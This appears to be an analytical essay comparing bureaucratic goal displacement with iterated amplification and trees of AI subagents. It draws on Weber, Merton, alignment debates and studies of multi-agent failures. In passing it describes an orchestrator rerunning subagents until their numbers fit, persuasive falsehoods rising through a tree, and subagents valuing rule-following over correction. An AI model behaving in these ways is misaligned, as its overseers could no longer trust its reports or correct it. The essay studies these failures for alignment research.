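# Goal displacement in bureaucracies as an analogy for trees of AI subagents

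## Bureaucracies, goal displacement and amplification trees

Goal displacement occurs when the members of an organisation come to pursue a means to its mission instead of the mission itself. The mission is the result the founders set the organisation up to achieve. Sociologists have described goal displacement since the early twentieth century, mostly in bureaucracies, which are public or private organisations that work through written rules, fixed duties and a hierarchy of offices.

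A similar structure appears in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Some researchers propose building a capable system out of many AI instances. One instance splits a hard task among others, called its subagents, which may split their parts again. The designers hope that if each subagent helps people understand and correct it, the whole tree will too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the best-known proposal of this kind, compared its tree to a bureaucracy. How well the analogy holds depends on which features of the bureaucracy and the tree are compared.

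### Weber's model

The standard account of bureaucracy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), in *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published after his death. Weber's chapter on bureaucracy lists six features. Officials have fixed areas of responsibility. Their offices form a hierarchy, with higher offices supervising lower ones. They work from written documents, "the files". They have specialist training. Their work requires their full working capacity. They manage the office by general rules, which are fairly stable and which a newcomer can learn. Weber applied this account to companies as well as governments, and thought the largest capitalist firms were "unequalled models of strict bureaucratic organization".

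In Weber's scheme, a higher office supervises a lower one but may not take over its business, which preserves the division of work. The official owes loyalty to the purpose of the office rather than to a person. Medieval office-holders had often treated a post as a source of income to exploit, and some had bought theirs. Weber's official draws a fixed salary and keeps public money apart from his own, so the design already guards against the crudest organisational failure, in which officials exploit their posts for private gain.

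Weber thought bureaucracy had spread because it was technically better than the alternatives. Notables, prominent locals who governed in their spare time, worked slowly and unsystematically, and committees had to compromise between conflicting interests. Bureaucracy was faster, cheaper, more precise and more continuous than either, and Weber compared its advantage to that of machines over production by hand. He conceded in a parenthesis that the apparatus also makes it harder to handle each case as that case requires, but he set the point aside as irrelevant to his argument. Much of the later literature on goal displacement is about this problem.

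No real ministry or hospital matches the list. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that Weber was constructing an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided picture to compare real cases against. He called such constructs utopias and meant this one neither as a description nor as advice. Later scholars often read it as one or the other and blamed him for red tape, though Sager and Rosser grant that some critics had a serious complaint about the model's empirical accuracy. The idealisation is convenient for a comparison with subagents, because the AI proposal also has an idealised version.

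### The faithful official

A hospital booking clerk may send back an urgent referral because the doctor left one box on the form empty, so the patient waits another fortnight. This is an example of goal displacement. The clerk gains nothing by it, and she may sincerely believe that complete forms protect patients. Audits and discipline exist to deal with corruption, such as taking money to move a patient up the waiting list, and disobedience, such as ignoring the booking rules out of dislike for a manager. But this clerk has followed her instructions, so closer supervision of her obedience would not help.

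The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits the sociologist Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democratic Party, with first observing the process. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels reported that socialists had come to treat the party organisation, their only means to socialism, as if it contained the revolution. The dictionary's definition is looser than the one above because it covers any replacement of an organisation's original goals. The entry adds that the new goals often serve the employees, which fits Michels's party leaders well enough but not the clerk.

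The American sociologist Robert K. Merton moved attention to people like her. In an essay of 1940, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), he described officials whose devotion to the rules turns "an instrumental value" into "a terminal value". He also thought it "much too facile and partly erroneous" to put bureaucrats' resistance to change down to vested interests alone, and he suspected that pride in their craft mattered more. This is the strand of the tradition that bears most directly on AI subagents, since it does not need members who are out for themselves. (It does need members with feelings about their work, which is a difficulty of another kind.)

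In a 1948 article, Philip Selznick extended the analysis from individual officials to whole organisations. He treated every organisation as both an economy, which spends resources on stated goals, and a structure that adapts to its surroundings. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, a later chapter on his work, similarly describes organisations as technical instruments that also carry the values of their members and of the society around them. Such an organisation can change its aims without any one person deciding that it should.

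Management researchers now often write of "mission drift" instead of goal displacement. *Anchors Aweigh*, an article in the *Academy of Management Review*, notes that a growing number of studies mention mission drift but that little is known about how it occurs. The idea is old and famous, but that doesn't show that the mechanisms behind it are well established, so each needs to be examined separately.

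### Amplification and distillation

Training an AI model requires a training signal, some way to tell good performance from bad. For many tasks, a person can supply it by showing how to do the task or judging the result. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, then at OpenAI, considered tasks too large for that, such as designing a transit system or securing a big computer network. Developers tend to fall back on a measurable stand-in, like user satisfaction, and a model that pursues the stand-in hard enough may learn to manipulate its users. The three researchers proposed iterated amplification, a method that builds the signal out of answers to smaller questions.

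Suppose the director of a hospital wants a plan to cut waiting times without harming patients. She cannot read every admission record, roster and budget line herself. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), suggests how she might proceed:

1. The director, H, trains a first assistant, A₀, to imitate what a competent person would do on small tasks.
2. She puts the hard question to herself with many copies of A₀ at hand. One copy finds out where patients wait longest, another looks for free clinic hours, a third works out costs. She reads their answers and composes her own. This is amplification: an agent answers a hard question by splitting it and consulting many copies of itself or of a similar agent.
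3. The group is slow and expensive, so she trains a new model, A₁, to give directly the answer that the group would have given. This is distillation.
4. She returns to step 2 with copies of A₁, which can take on larger pieces, and distils the result into A₂.

In one line, with n counting the rounds:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

The growth is fast. Let the first assistant count as one person's worth of thinking, and let every amplified answer combine one person's judgement with k consultations. If distillation loses nothing, the model after n rounds stands in for

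Nₙ = 1 + k·Nₙ₋₁ = (kⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1)

people. With four consultations per question that gives 5 after the first round, then 21, 85 and 341. Christiano and his co-authors started lower, with a model that answered at random and first learned to copy the easy answers, but the arithmetic has the same shape.

Their modest experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human who splits the questions. The model learned almost as fast as one that had seen the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. Christiano and colleagues said that these results don't show whether people can usefully split messy real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex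 goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which introduced the idea to the public, described it as being in its "very early stages".

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is what the procedure becomes when nothing limits it. The name is deliberately recursive. A person has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the machine. She consults simulated copies of herself, who consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody can build this, but like Weber's ideal type, it is a tool for reasoning. We can use it to consider what a perfect tree would do before worrying about faulty copies.

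Cut off after a few levels, the hospital's tree might look like this:

```
Hospital director (human)
 └─ Root: plan to cut waiting times without harming patients
     ├─ Data: where, and for how long, do patients wait?
     │    ├─ emergency department records
     │    └─ outpatient records
     ├─ Scheduling: which timetable would shorten the waits?
     ├─ Costs: what would each change cost?
     └─ Drafting: write the plan for the director
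```

The hospital's root can be the director herself or an AI instance that splits the task for her and answers to her. In the 2018 experiments, a second model learned to predict how H would split questions and combine answers, and then did most of that work. Each subagent receives a subgoal, which is its part of the task, and whatever background the node above passes down. It reports back to that node, which is its overseer, meaning the person or system whose instructions and corrections it should accept. An amplification tree is a hierarchy of subagents with one root that answers to a human.

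Training does not preserve the tree. Each round splits a question only one level deep, with the model that answers the subquestions standing in for the deeper levels, and Christiano and colleagues expected the finished model to reach its answers in its own way. Organisational failures still matter because the finished model learns from the group's answers. If those answers had drifted from the director's purpose, a model that copied them well would copy the drift too, and the director would no longer have separate departments to inspect.

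### Corrigibility from round to round

Christiano wanted assistants that could compete with unaligned AI and "only try to help their operators", as *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary he endorsed, puts it. He called this disposition corrigibility. Other researchers had often used the word narrowly, for an agent that respects an off-switch. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), he used it for any AI that helps him find out whether he built the right system and fix his mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, make better decisions, keep effective control of his resources, and ensure that his AI systems continue to do these things. A corrigible agent, then, is disposed to help its overseers stay informed, correct it, redirect it and switch it off.

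This requires much more than obedience. If a corrigible scheduling subagent noticed that its fastest timetable delayed cancer scans, it would tell the root without being asked. The booking clerk with her incomplete form and most of Merton's officials don't meet that standard. Anyone applying the sociology to AI has to account for the fact that corrigible subagents would be better colleagues than the people in the case studies.

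The hope that corrigibility lasts through training has the form of a proof by induction. The first assistant is corrigible. If Aₙ is corrigible, so is the group H forms with its copies, and if that group is corrigible, so is Aₙ₊₁, the model distilled from it. Every later model is therefore corrigible. Cotra states the two conditional steps in terms of alignment more generally and lists them as conditions that seem necessary but are probably not sufficient. Christiano adds that a corrigible group would keep trying to correct drift in its own values, unless the drift had already destroyed its corrigibility. He called this reasoning "not at all formal".

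How organisations behave is relevant to the amplification step. Cotra's reason for hope about this step is that each copy still makes each decision as a human assistant would. This infers the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of its members, which students of bureaucracy have learned to distrust. She also argues that delegation makes people more capable, citing the chief executive who achieves far more with a large team than alone. If companies are evidence for what a tree of assistants can do, their characteristic failures should count as evidence too.

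### Today's orchestrators and subagents

Soon after amplification was proposed, a non-profit called Ought set out to gather evidence on whether the amplification step works. One of the plans in Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) builds on amplification and also has the amplified group occasionally inspect the model being trained. Papers from 2026 mostly treat amplification as a precursor. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists it among the ways to produce training signals for hard questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) names it as one of several methods that rely on splitting tasks, and warns that subtasks can lose context or be under-specified. It also treats the question of which tasks can be usefully split as still open, as the toy experiments had left it eight years earlier.

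The vocabulary of amplification is also used for work that does not follow the original idea. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a smaller model learns from five million recorded runs of a larger model operating computers and web pages. The pipeline is meant to improve capability, and no human splits questions in it.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a post of March 2026, dismisses amplification (the A in IDA, iterated distillation and amplification) as a dead end, arguing that systems built this way would be too weak to matter once someone invents superintelligence. It tries to rescue a related idea of Christiano's, an agent that rates each plan by what its supervisor would think of it now, so that a plan to deceive her scores badly before the agent carries it out. The post neither offers nor claims to offer a complete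 plan for alignment. Its objection to amplification is about capability, though, and developers have meanwhile started building trees of agents for reasons unrelated to Christiano's programme.

In a typical subagent system, an orchestrator plans how to meet the user's request, hands the parts to subagents and assembles what they return. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls such collectives a "partial organizational analogue". They divide work into roles, fall into routines and produce results that no single agent produced, but they are held together by prompts, shared memory, tool permissions and automatic checks rather than by pay, status, trust and professional identity. Liu compared seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and also recorded real runs on work such as software repair and legal review. Arrangements that imitated human teams often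 did worse when they added handovers that lost information or rounds of discussion among agents prone to the same errors. Liu rightly presents these results as evidence about mechanisms and not as an estimate for agent systems in general, since the simulation's designer chose its costs.

An orchestrator with its subagents looks very like the hospital's tree, but the resemblance can mislead. Developers commonly train today's agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completed tasks, whereas amplification would have them learn from the answers of an overseen group. The contrast is not absolute, since Christiano and colleagues expected that many applications would turn the group's judgements into a reward and train on that. Current subagents also run code and change files, while the subagents of 2018 only answered questions. Developers now deploy the tree itself instead of discarding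 it after training.

The most important difference is that nobody has shown today's agents to be corrigible. When an orchestrator loses track of what its user wanted, the cause may be how the tree divides and passes on the work, or one of the agents may never have been corrigible. Such a case shows that the failure happens among AI agents, but showing that it would also happen among corrigible ones requires a separate argument.

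Suppose the hospital has the better tree, in which every node is corrigible. Its data subagent reports what it found and what it could not find. Its scheduling subagent changes course when the root tells it to, and the root would stop if the director told it to. What could still go wrong?

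## Why organisations fail, and which explanations fit subagents

Suppose the hospital's director receives a plan that shortens the average wait by moving the most complicated patients to the back of the queue. If people had written it, she could suspect several causes. The head of scheduling may have had a bonus that depended on the average. Or he may have shared her goal but not known, as the ward doctors did, that those patients get worse while they wait. Or the hospital may have spent ten years promoting managers with good averages, until most of its managers sincerely judged the hospital by its averages.

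Each suspicion points to a different source of failure: private interests, divided information or selection. Private interests are what members want for themselves, such as money, promotion or a quiet life. Information is divided when different members hold different facts needed for a good decision. Selection occurs when a process keeps certain people, habits or messages and drops others, gradually producing a pattern that nobody chose. AI training is a form of selection because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

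We assume that corrigible subagents have no private interests that compete with their overseers' wishes. We can then test any failure in the organisational literature by asking whether it would still happen if the people involved had no such interests. If it would, corrigibility alone won't prevent it in subagents.

Assuming that every node is corrigible also means assuming that training has not yet produced one that isn't. Each round of distillation trains a new model, so the assumption must be justified again each time. Even if it holds, selection can still affect which answers, plans and ways of splitting a task end up in the final report.

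### Teams with identical aims

In the 1950s the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to develop a theory of groups whose members all want the same thing. They called such a group a team. Some state of the world, x, comes about with known probabilities. Member i observes only a part of it, yᵢ, and follows a rule, αᵢ, that turns each possible observation into an action. Everyone receives the same payoff, u, which depends on all the actions and on x. The team looks for the rules that maximise the expected payoff:

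E[u(α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ), x)]

The formula omits wages, monitoring and punishment because everyone would behave the same way without supervision. If the team still does worse than one person who could see all of x and take every action, the reason is that information is divided among its members.

An example with one bit of information shows this. The hospital's scanner is free either in the morning or in the afternoon, with equal probability. Subagent A has to book the scans, but only subagent B can see when the scanner is free. Both want the booking to match, and neither is selfish, lazy or disobedient. Without a message from B, A is right half the time, however it chooses. With a one-bit message, it is always right.

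A corrigible B would obviously send the message, so the example may look too easy. But suppose B knows ten such facts, its report has room for one bit, and A will need one of the ten without B knowing which. If they agree that B always reports the first fact, A is right with probability

1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/2 = 0.55

With the best possible code, B reports whichever value is more common among the ten facts, and this gets A to only about 0.62. If A can first tell B which fact it needs, a one-bit reply brings the figure back to 1. Asking questions therefore helps a great deal, and corrigible agents should be good at it. But A must know there is something to ask about, and a scheduling subagent that has never heard of the scanner won't ask when the scanner is free.

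A and B may fail to coordinate even when both know that the scanner has broken down. If neither knows that the other has heard, each may plan on the assumption that the other still expects it to work.

Team theory proves that helpful agents can fail as a group, but not how often they will. It also assumes that someone has already worked out the best rules and given them to everyone, whereas real organisations and trees of subagents have to find their rules as they go.

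### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2018 Yudkowsky published a critique of amplification that included Christiano's replies. He warned that he might be criticising his own misreading, but he could not see why a group should inherit the alignment of its members. Christiano had once described to him a system of people who each live for a single day and route one another's phone numbers, without anyone understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

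The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages, so well that people outside take the room for a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that following rules isn't understanding. Yudkowsky supposes instead that the room as a whole does understand Chinese. The man inside still doesn't, so if someone passes in a menu, the room can order dinner without his taste in food affecting the order. Good people could likewise operate the parts of a machine whose plans none of them understood, and their goodness couldn't affect the plans. On Yudkowsky's view, an agent's alignment applies to what the agent understands.

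Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out the enormous matrix that describes it. He supposed that a large group of workers, each starting with arithmetic and able to get only as far as algebra in their one day, invented this technique by carrying out a procedure that none of them understood. No worker could then tell whether the group was using it for good or ill. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do nice things, but as he understood the training set-up, each simulated person had only a day.

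Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned "neurons" must be aligned. He wrote that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search hard for whatever scores well. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful searching internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such a search, and repeat. He conceded that aligned agents could still carry out a misaligned search together, which would leave the scheme with the original problem. He attributed the disagreement to different views about how far thinking can be split into pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

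Yudkowsky and Christiano worried about different sources of failure. Yudkowsky's bureaucracy is an extreme case of divided information, while Christiano's reply is mostly about selection. A tree with no harmful search in it could still send the complicated patients to the back of the queue, because no node held both the queueing rule and the medical facts. Christiano could fairly call that a mistake rather than misalignment. He expected imperfect assistants to make mistakes often, and wanted a design in which those mistakes did not make them unsafe. The distinction matters to the director because she can correct an honest mistake if she finds it. But the plan has still displaced her mission, and she depends on the same tree to find the mistake.

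### Wentworth and Wei Dai

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, wrote a deliberately uncharitable rant on the subject, which he said conveyed his intuitions and not his considered judgement. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people honestly trying to help, so a tree of helpful assistants is less new than its supporters think.

Wentworth thinks well-meaning organisations fail because good interfaces are scarce. An interface is a way of splitting a problem so that people can work on the pieces without constantly consulting each other. Production lines and many competitive markets are good splits, but people find it hard to discover new ones. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows what she wants but little law, while her lawyer knows the law but only roughly what she wants. Wentworth expects the pair usually to write a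 worse contract than an owner who was also a lawyer, even though both are trying. This problem persists although people have had centuries and plenty of money to spend on it. A tree for aligning AI would need good splits for nearly every problem it met, and then for the subproblems, and a single bad split could spoil the result. People who don't already know a field also find it hard to tell whose answer is best.

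Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to alignment debates, objected that Wentworth had applied intuitions about human institutions to trees without explaining why they should still hold despite two large differences. Real people have different interests and values, even if most of them consciously try to help. They are also expensive, so institutions have to economise on them, whereas a tree could add coordinators very cheaply, so coordination might no longer be scarce.

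Wentworth didn't think either difference was central. Most such proposals build the tree from imitations of people, and he expected the imitations to have human failings, such as a reflex to play down evidence against one's own answer. This is a good objection to trees of imitated humans, but it is weaker for subagents that really are corrigible. On cost, he argued that if extra coordinators were so useful, institutions would already spend the largest part of their budgets on them. But he also suggested that managers, who do the hiring, may avoid coordinators who would compete with them for influence. If so, private interests are again part of the problem, which supports Wei Dai's argument.

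Wei Dai argued mainly from the theory of the firm, the branch of economics that studies why companies exist when everyone could instead trade as an independent contractor. He said its models all depend on participants with different interests. If the participants have the same interests, most of the inefficiencies disappear and large hierarchical firms become hard to explain. Wentworth had read some of the same research and came to think the real difficulty was credit assignment, working out which contribution led to which result. Economists usually treat this as an incentive problem, but prices also carry information that people with a shared aim would still need.

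Another commenter had seen this at home. Early in the pandemic, his shared house spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks with friends. The residents then agreed that they could each do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. They trusted one another to report honestly, but the charge still ended most of the negotiation because each person could see how much risk their outings posed to the others.

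Wei Dai accepted that finding out such costs takes work, but said that HCH has unlimited free labour to do it. He asked why shared aims and free labour together would not be enough. Dai was himself sceptical of HCH, and thought only that Wentworth was too confident. Wentworth pointed to start-ups of about twenty people, where he had seen little fighting over credit but many coordination problems. He also thought that persuasive messages could rise through a tree whether or not they were true, which is a form of selection.

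Team theory partly supports both men. It is a body of economics in which interests never conflict and organisation still matters, so Wei Dai's argument cannot rest on economics as a whole. But in the scanner example a longer report removes the loss completely, and free labour could provide longer reports. A thousand extra subagents could ask about everything, including scanners. Someone would then have to read the answers, and free labour lower in the tree doesn't give the director more time. She can delegate the reading too, but then she has to trust a summary. Whether free labour is enough therefore depends on how well summaries keep what matters, and neither man could settle that by appealing to companies.

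Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, sided with Wei Dai and listed further differences:

- Typical members of a bureaucracy don't seem aligned with its goals, while each AI agent would, he hoped, just be trying to do its task.
- One model fills every post, so designers can work out an elaborate protocol once and use it everywhere. In a human bureaucracy the effort grows with the number of staff.
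- After 100 rounds with two subquestions each, the tree approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, a number with 31 digits. Strategies that no human organisation could try become available.
- The outside world imposes rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore, and presumably would not do so here.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said that if so much depended on them, proposals should make them much more central and someone should be testing them on people now. He wasn't persuaded that the size of the tree would help, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and one could defend any scheme by supposing that things change at enormous scale. Shah conceded that selection could be a major problem for these trees, but didn't think the evidence showed that it was bad enough to make teams of agents useless.

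### How subagents differ from officials

The debate covered some of the differences between an official and a subagent, but there are others, and several affect more than one source of failure.

| | An official | A subagent | Effect on the sources of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Wants pay, promotion and a good name | Has no post to keep | Removes most private interests |
| Lifespan | Serves for years and picks up unwritten knowledge | May exist for one task | Divides information further, because experience ends with the task |
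| Copying | Differs from every colleague | Can share one model with all its colleagues | Reduces rivalry and makes common protocols cheap, but copies tend to share blind spots |
| Cost | Takes a salary and years of training | Costs little to add | Allows more checking, but also adds handovers and gives selection more answers to work on |
| Records | Leaves patchy files and settles much in conversation | Can leave a complete log | Makes hiding harder, and eases divided information if somebody reads the log |
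| Resets | Remembers old quarrels and old lessons | Can start again from a clean state | Removes grudges, loses lessons, and allows reruns until an answer pleases |

The analogy is weakest for explanations that depend on careers. An account of bureaucracy based on promotion, budgets or job security applies to a tree of corrigible subagents only if something else plays the same role. Merton's account of officials who become attached to rules is harder to dismiss, because a model trained on human writing might reproduce that attachment without the pride that produces it in officials.

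Logs help less than one might expect. By the fourth round, the hospital's log would cover the work of 341 people, so although it would contain the explanation of any bad plan, the director would still have to know where to look.

Resets allow a kind of selection that human offices rarely have. A root agent can reset its costing subagent and rerun it until the numbers fit, whereas a manager who dislikes a committee's conclusion can't make the committee forget its work and start again. The root agent may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it may sincerely believe the earlier numbers were errors.

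### Experiments on teams

The non-profit Ought produced the best-known early evidence. In one of its experiments, people took turns working on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of maths problems meant to be solved by computer. Each person worked for a few minutes and wrote down their thoughts in a shared document for the next person to continue from. A participant told Wentworth that the document was mostly useless. People spent their turns catching up, repeated one another's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually somebody, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in five minutes. Wentworth says Ought's own write-up basically agrees.

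He took this as confirmation. Shah replied that he had expected the result but did not share the pessimism. For a hard puzzle, he had predicted a slowdown of more than fifty times, or over 250 hours of work spread across 1,500 people. For an easier one, he had thought it plausible that the fifth person would ignore the first four and work out the answer. He would have been much more hopeful about thirty-minute turns, and he thought the players could have done better by agreeing on a protocol in advance. The experiment also arranged people in a chain, not a tree, so it tested whether they can hand over unfinished thinking more than whether they can divide a problem. It does show that people can fail when information is divided among them, even if they have no obvious reason to work against each other. It is unclear how much this predicts about language models, which can read a long document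 in seconds.

The most detailed evidence for language models comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,642 traces, which are records of complete runs, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general office-style work. In tests of seven open-source systems, failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent.

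To find out why, six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines, and identified 14 types of failure without starting from a preset list. Three of the experts then labelled traces separately and refined the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

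Cemri and colleagues classed 44.2 per cent of the failures as problems of system design. Agents repeated steps they had already taken (15.7 per cent), did not recognise that the task was finished (12.4), ignored requirements of the task (11.8), lost earlier context (2.8) or stepped outside their role (1.5). The remaining failures were misalignment between agents, meaning poor coordination rather than hostile goals, and faulty checking of the result. One trace resembles the scanner example. An agent in charge of a phone application didn't tell its supervisor what format the username had to take, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing.

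The agents had no salaries or careers, so private interests in the usual sense cannot explain these failure rates. Incompetence can explain many of the failures, since a single weak model also repeats itself and misses requirements. Most of the runs used GPT-4o or models of similar age, which today's models far surpass, so the rates are out of date. We also can't tell from a list of failures alone whether the organisation or its members were at fault.

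An intervention by Cemri and colleagues does better in that respect. ChatDev, one of the frameworks, imitates a software company, and its chief product officer sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. When the researchers gave the chief executive the final say in the workflow, task success rose by 9.4 per cent. They concluded that better design can improve results with the same underlying model, but that isolated repairs are often not enough. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they also predict that better models won't remove all of these failures, since organisations of sophisticated people can fail badly too. They base that prediction on human organisations, and their data on agents can't support it.

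*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to newer models carrying out investigations. Incorrect checking distinguished failed runs from successful ones more sharply than any other failure. It appeared in 66 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14 per cent of its successful ones, compared with 94 and 50 per cent for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some of that gap is almost inevitable, since a run often succeeds because a check caught the mistake. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a faulty check, so a good result is poor evidence that the checking works.

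The types of failure also depend on how a system divides its information. Cemri's teams mostly shared an orchestrator and a workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private records and act for different people. Some of the earlier failures disappear there because they require a shared process. These include repeated steps, the most common system-design problem in Cemri's data. Other failures get worse, such as not asking for clarification, and new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs. An amplification tree falls between these two cases, since its nodes see different things but ultimately serve one person. It is therefore hard to know how many of the problems among agents with private records would remain if they all worked for the same person.

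*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier engineering work on accidents that arise from interactions among controllers even though every component works as designed. It concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the system. If so, certifying every subagent as corrigible would be useful, but the director would still need to test the tree as a whole.

### Disputes over the organisational analogy

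Researchers who build or study agent teams disagree about how much organisation theory they can use. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) uses most of it. Herbert Simon and James March argued in the 1950s that people have limited attention and memory, so they form organisations to divide up problems that no individual could handle. A language model can also attend to only a limited amount of text at once. The paper calls this limit "directly analogous" to the human one and concludes that designers should make groups reliable through their structure rather than through the training of individual agents.

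The analogy with limited attention is sound within limits, and it explains why information would remain divided even without private interests. But the conclusion about training doesn't follow from it. Even a tree with an excellent structure depends on subagents that report honestly and accept correction, and amplification is supposed to produce such subagents through training.

Liu, who regards agent collectives as only a partial analogue of organisations, takes the costs that economists associate with firms and replaces most of them. In the classic accounts of Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, people spend resources on bargaining, writing contracts, and guarding against partners who exploit them. Liu's agents spend theirs on "contextual transaction cost", the cost of making what one agent knows usable by the next. A planner's instructions must make sense to the agent that carries them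 out, and that agent's claims must arrive with enough evidence for a reviewer to check. Adding agents pays only if

gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking > added costs of moving context, computing and governance risk

Liu offers this as an account of the forces involved, not as a universal law. It is close to what Wei Dai said was missing, a theory of organisation that doesn't require anyone to be selfish. It also makes Shah's identical copies look less attractive, because agents that share a model are likely to share its errors, and a debate among them can then produce agreement without new evidence. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes to make systems reliable through redundancy and consensus, so its scheme has to overcome this problem.

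Some organisational principles may need to be adapted before they apply to subagents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends organisational thinking but notes that language models lack bodies and genuine human experience, and that they make decisions differently from people, which designers must allow for.

*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism of the borrowed vocabulary. It describes a "phantom bureaucracy", a team of agents with the job titles of a software company but none of its memory. A user makes a vague request. The product-manager agent fills the gaps by inventing a detailed specification, the developer agent builds it skilfully, and the testing agent confirms that the product matches the specification. Every agent has done its job, but the user gets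 something nobody wanted. In a human company, the paper argues, a developer would remember earlier decisions, notice the contradiction and object. Human hierarchies work because of this shared history, which agents don't acquire by being arranged in the same organisation chart.

Wang and colleagues offer a conceptual argument with an invented case, so it cannot show how often this happens. They also overrate human companies, which have shipped many products that nobody asked for. They propose storing the project's memory in a shared environment that guides each new agent, and so concede that designers can supply what the agents lack. Corrigibility would help at the top of their example, where a corrigible product manager should ask the user what she meant instead of guessing. It would help much less further down. A corrigible developer would be willing to report that the specification contradicts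 a decision from last year, but could do so only if someone had told it about the decision.

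## Following rules for their own sake

The booking clerk who returned an urgent referral because one box was empty had learned that complete forms were part of doing her job well. In his 1940 essay, Merton explained how a well-run organisation could turn a sensible employee into an official like her. His explanation combines several causes, only some of which could affect a subagent.

### Merton's mechanism

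A hospital ward can plan its day only if the pharmacy, the laboratory and the porters follow their procedures. Merton thought that rules alone could not make an organisation this reliable, and that it also had to instil in its staff strong feelings about duty, the limits of their authority and doing routine work methodically.

Organisations often instil more of this devotion than the work requires. Merton compared the surplus to the spare strength an engineer builds into a bridge. But it also shifts officials' feelings from the organisation's aims to the details of the rules, until they value following a rule whatever it achieves. In ordinary cases nobody can see the difference, because following the rule also serves its purpose. When a case arises that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, the official applies the rule anyway, and the devotion that usually makes the organisation efficient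 has the opposite effect. Merton called this behaviour ritualism. He thought officials seldom notice it, because they would first have to detach themselves from what the rules mean to them.

His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. The Department of Labor ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, even though he went on a ship flying the American flag, as a valued member of an American expedition, to a region America had some claim to.

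The example is less clear-cut than Merton made it seem. The naturalisation bureau explained that counting the expedition's base as American soil would mean deciding an international question that was not its business. An official who settled a territorial claim to help one deserving pilot would be more worrying than one who refused. The residence rule probably did defeat its own purpose in Balchen's case, but making an exception was a decision for someone with wider authority than the official who handled his papers.

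### Careers, loyalty and training

Merton gave several reasons why officials become attached to rules. One is that promotion by seniority, pensions and regular pay rises reward conformity, and officials adapt their thoughts and feelings to the prospect of these rewards. Another is group loyalty. Officials who wait their turn for promotion have little reason to compete, so they come to feel that they share a fate and defend their common interests. Merton cited officials who felt slighted by a newly elected superior and kept information from him, or brought him more documents than he could sign, let alone read. A third reason is pride in established technique, which Merton found even among pickpockets, who would take extra risks to bring off an admired method.

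All of these reasons require someone with a livelihood, colleagues or self-respect, but Merton's remaining reason, "trained incapacity", does not. He borrowed the term from the economist Thorstein Veblen for skills that become blind spots when conditions change. His example, taken from the critic Kenneth Burke, is a flock of chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings. One day the same bell calls them to slaughter, and they come because that response has always worked and they can't tell from the bell that its meaning has changed.

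Trained incapacity is weaker than goal displacement, though. The chickens fail to notice that the situation is new, while Merton's ritualist may notice and apply the rule anyway because he has come to value compliance. A corrigible subagent that misapplies a rule through ignorance will change course as soon as someone gives it more information. One that has come to value compliance itself might not, which would make it less corrigible than its designers had assumed.

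### How well the theory has been tested

Merton supported his theory with illustrations rather than measurements. Besides Balchen, his examples include unemployed workers in Greenwich who complained that the clerks at the employment exchange were abrupt and superior. He ended the essay with research questions, including whether bureaucracies select certain personalities or create them.

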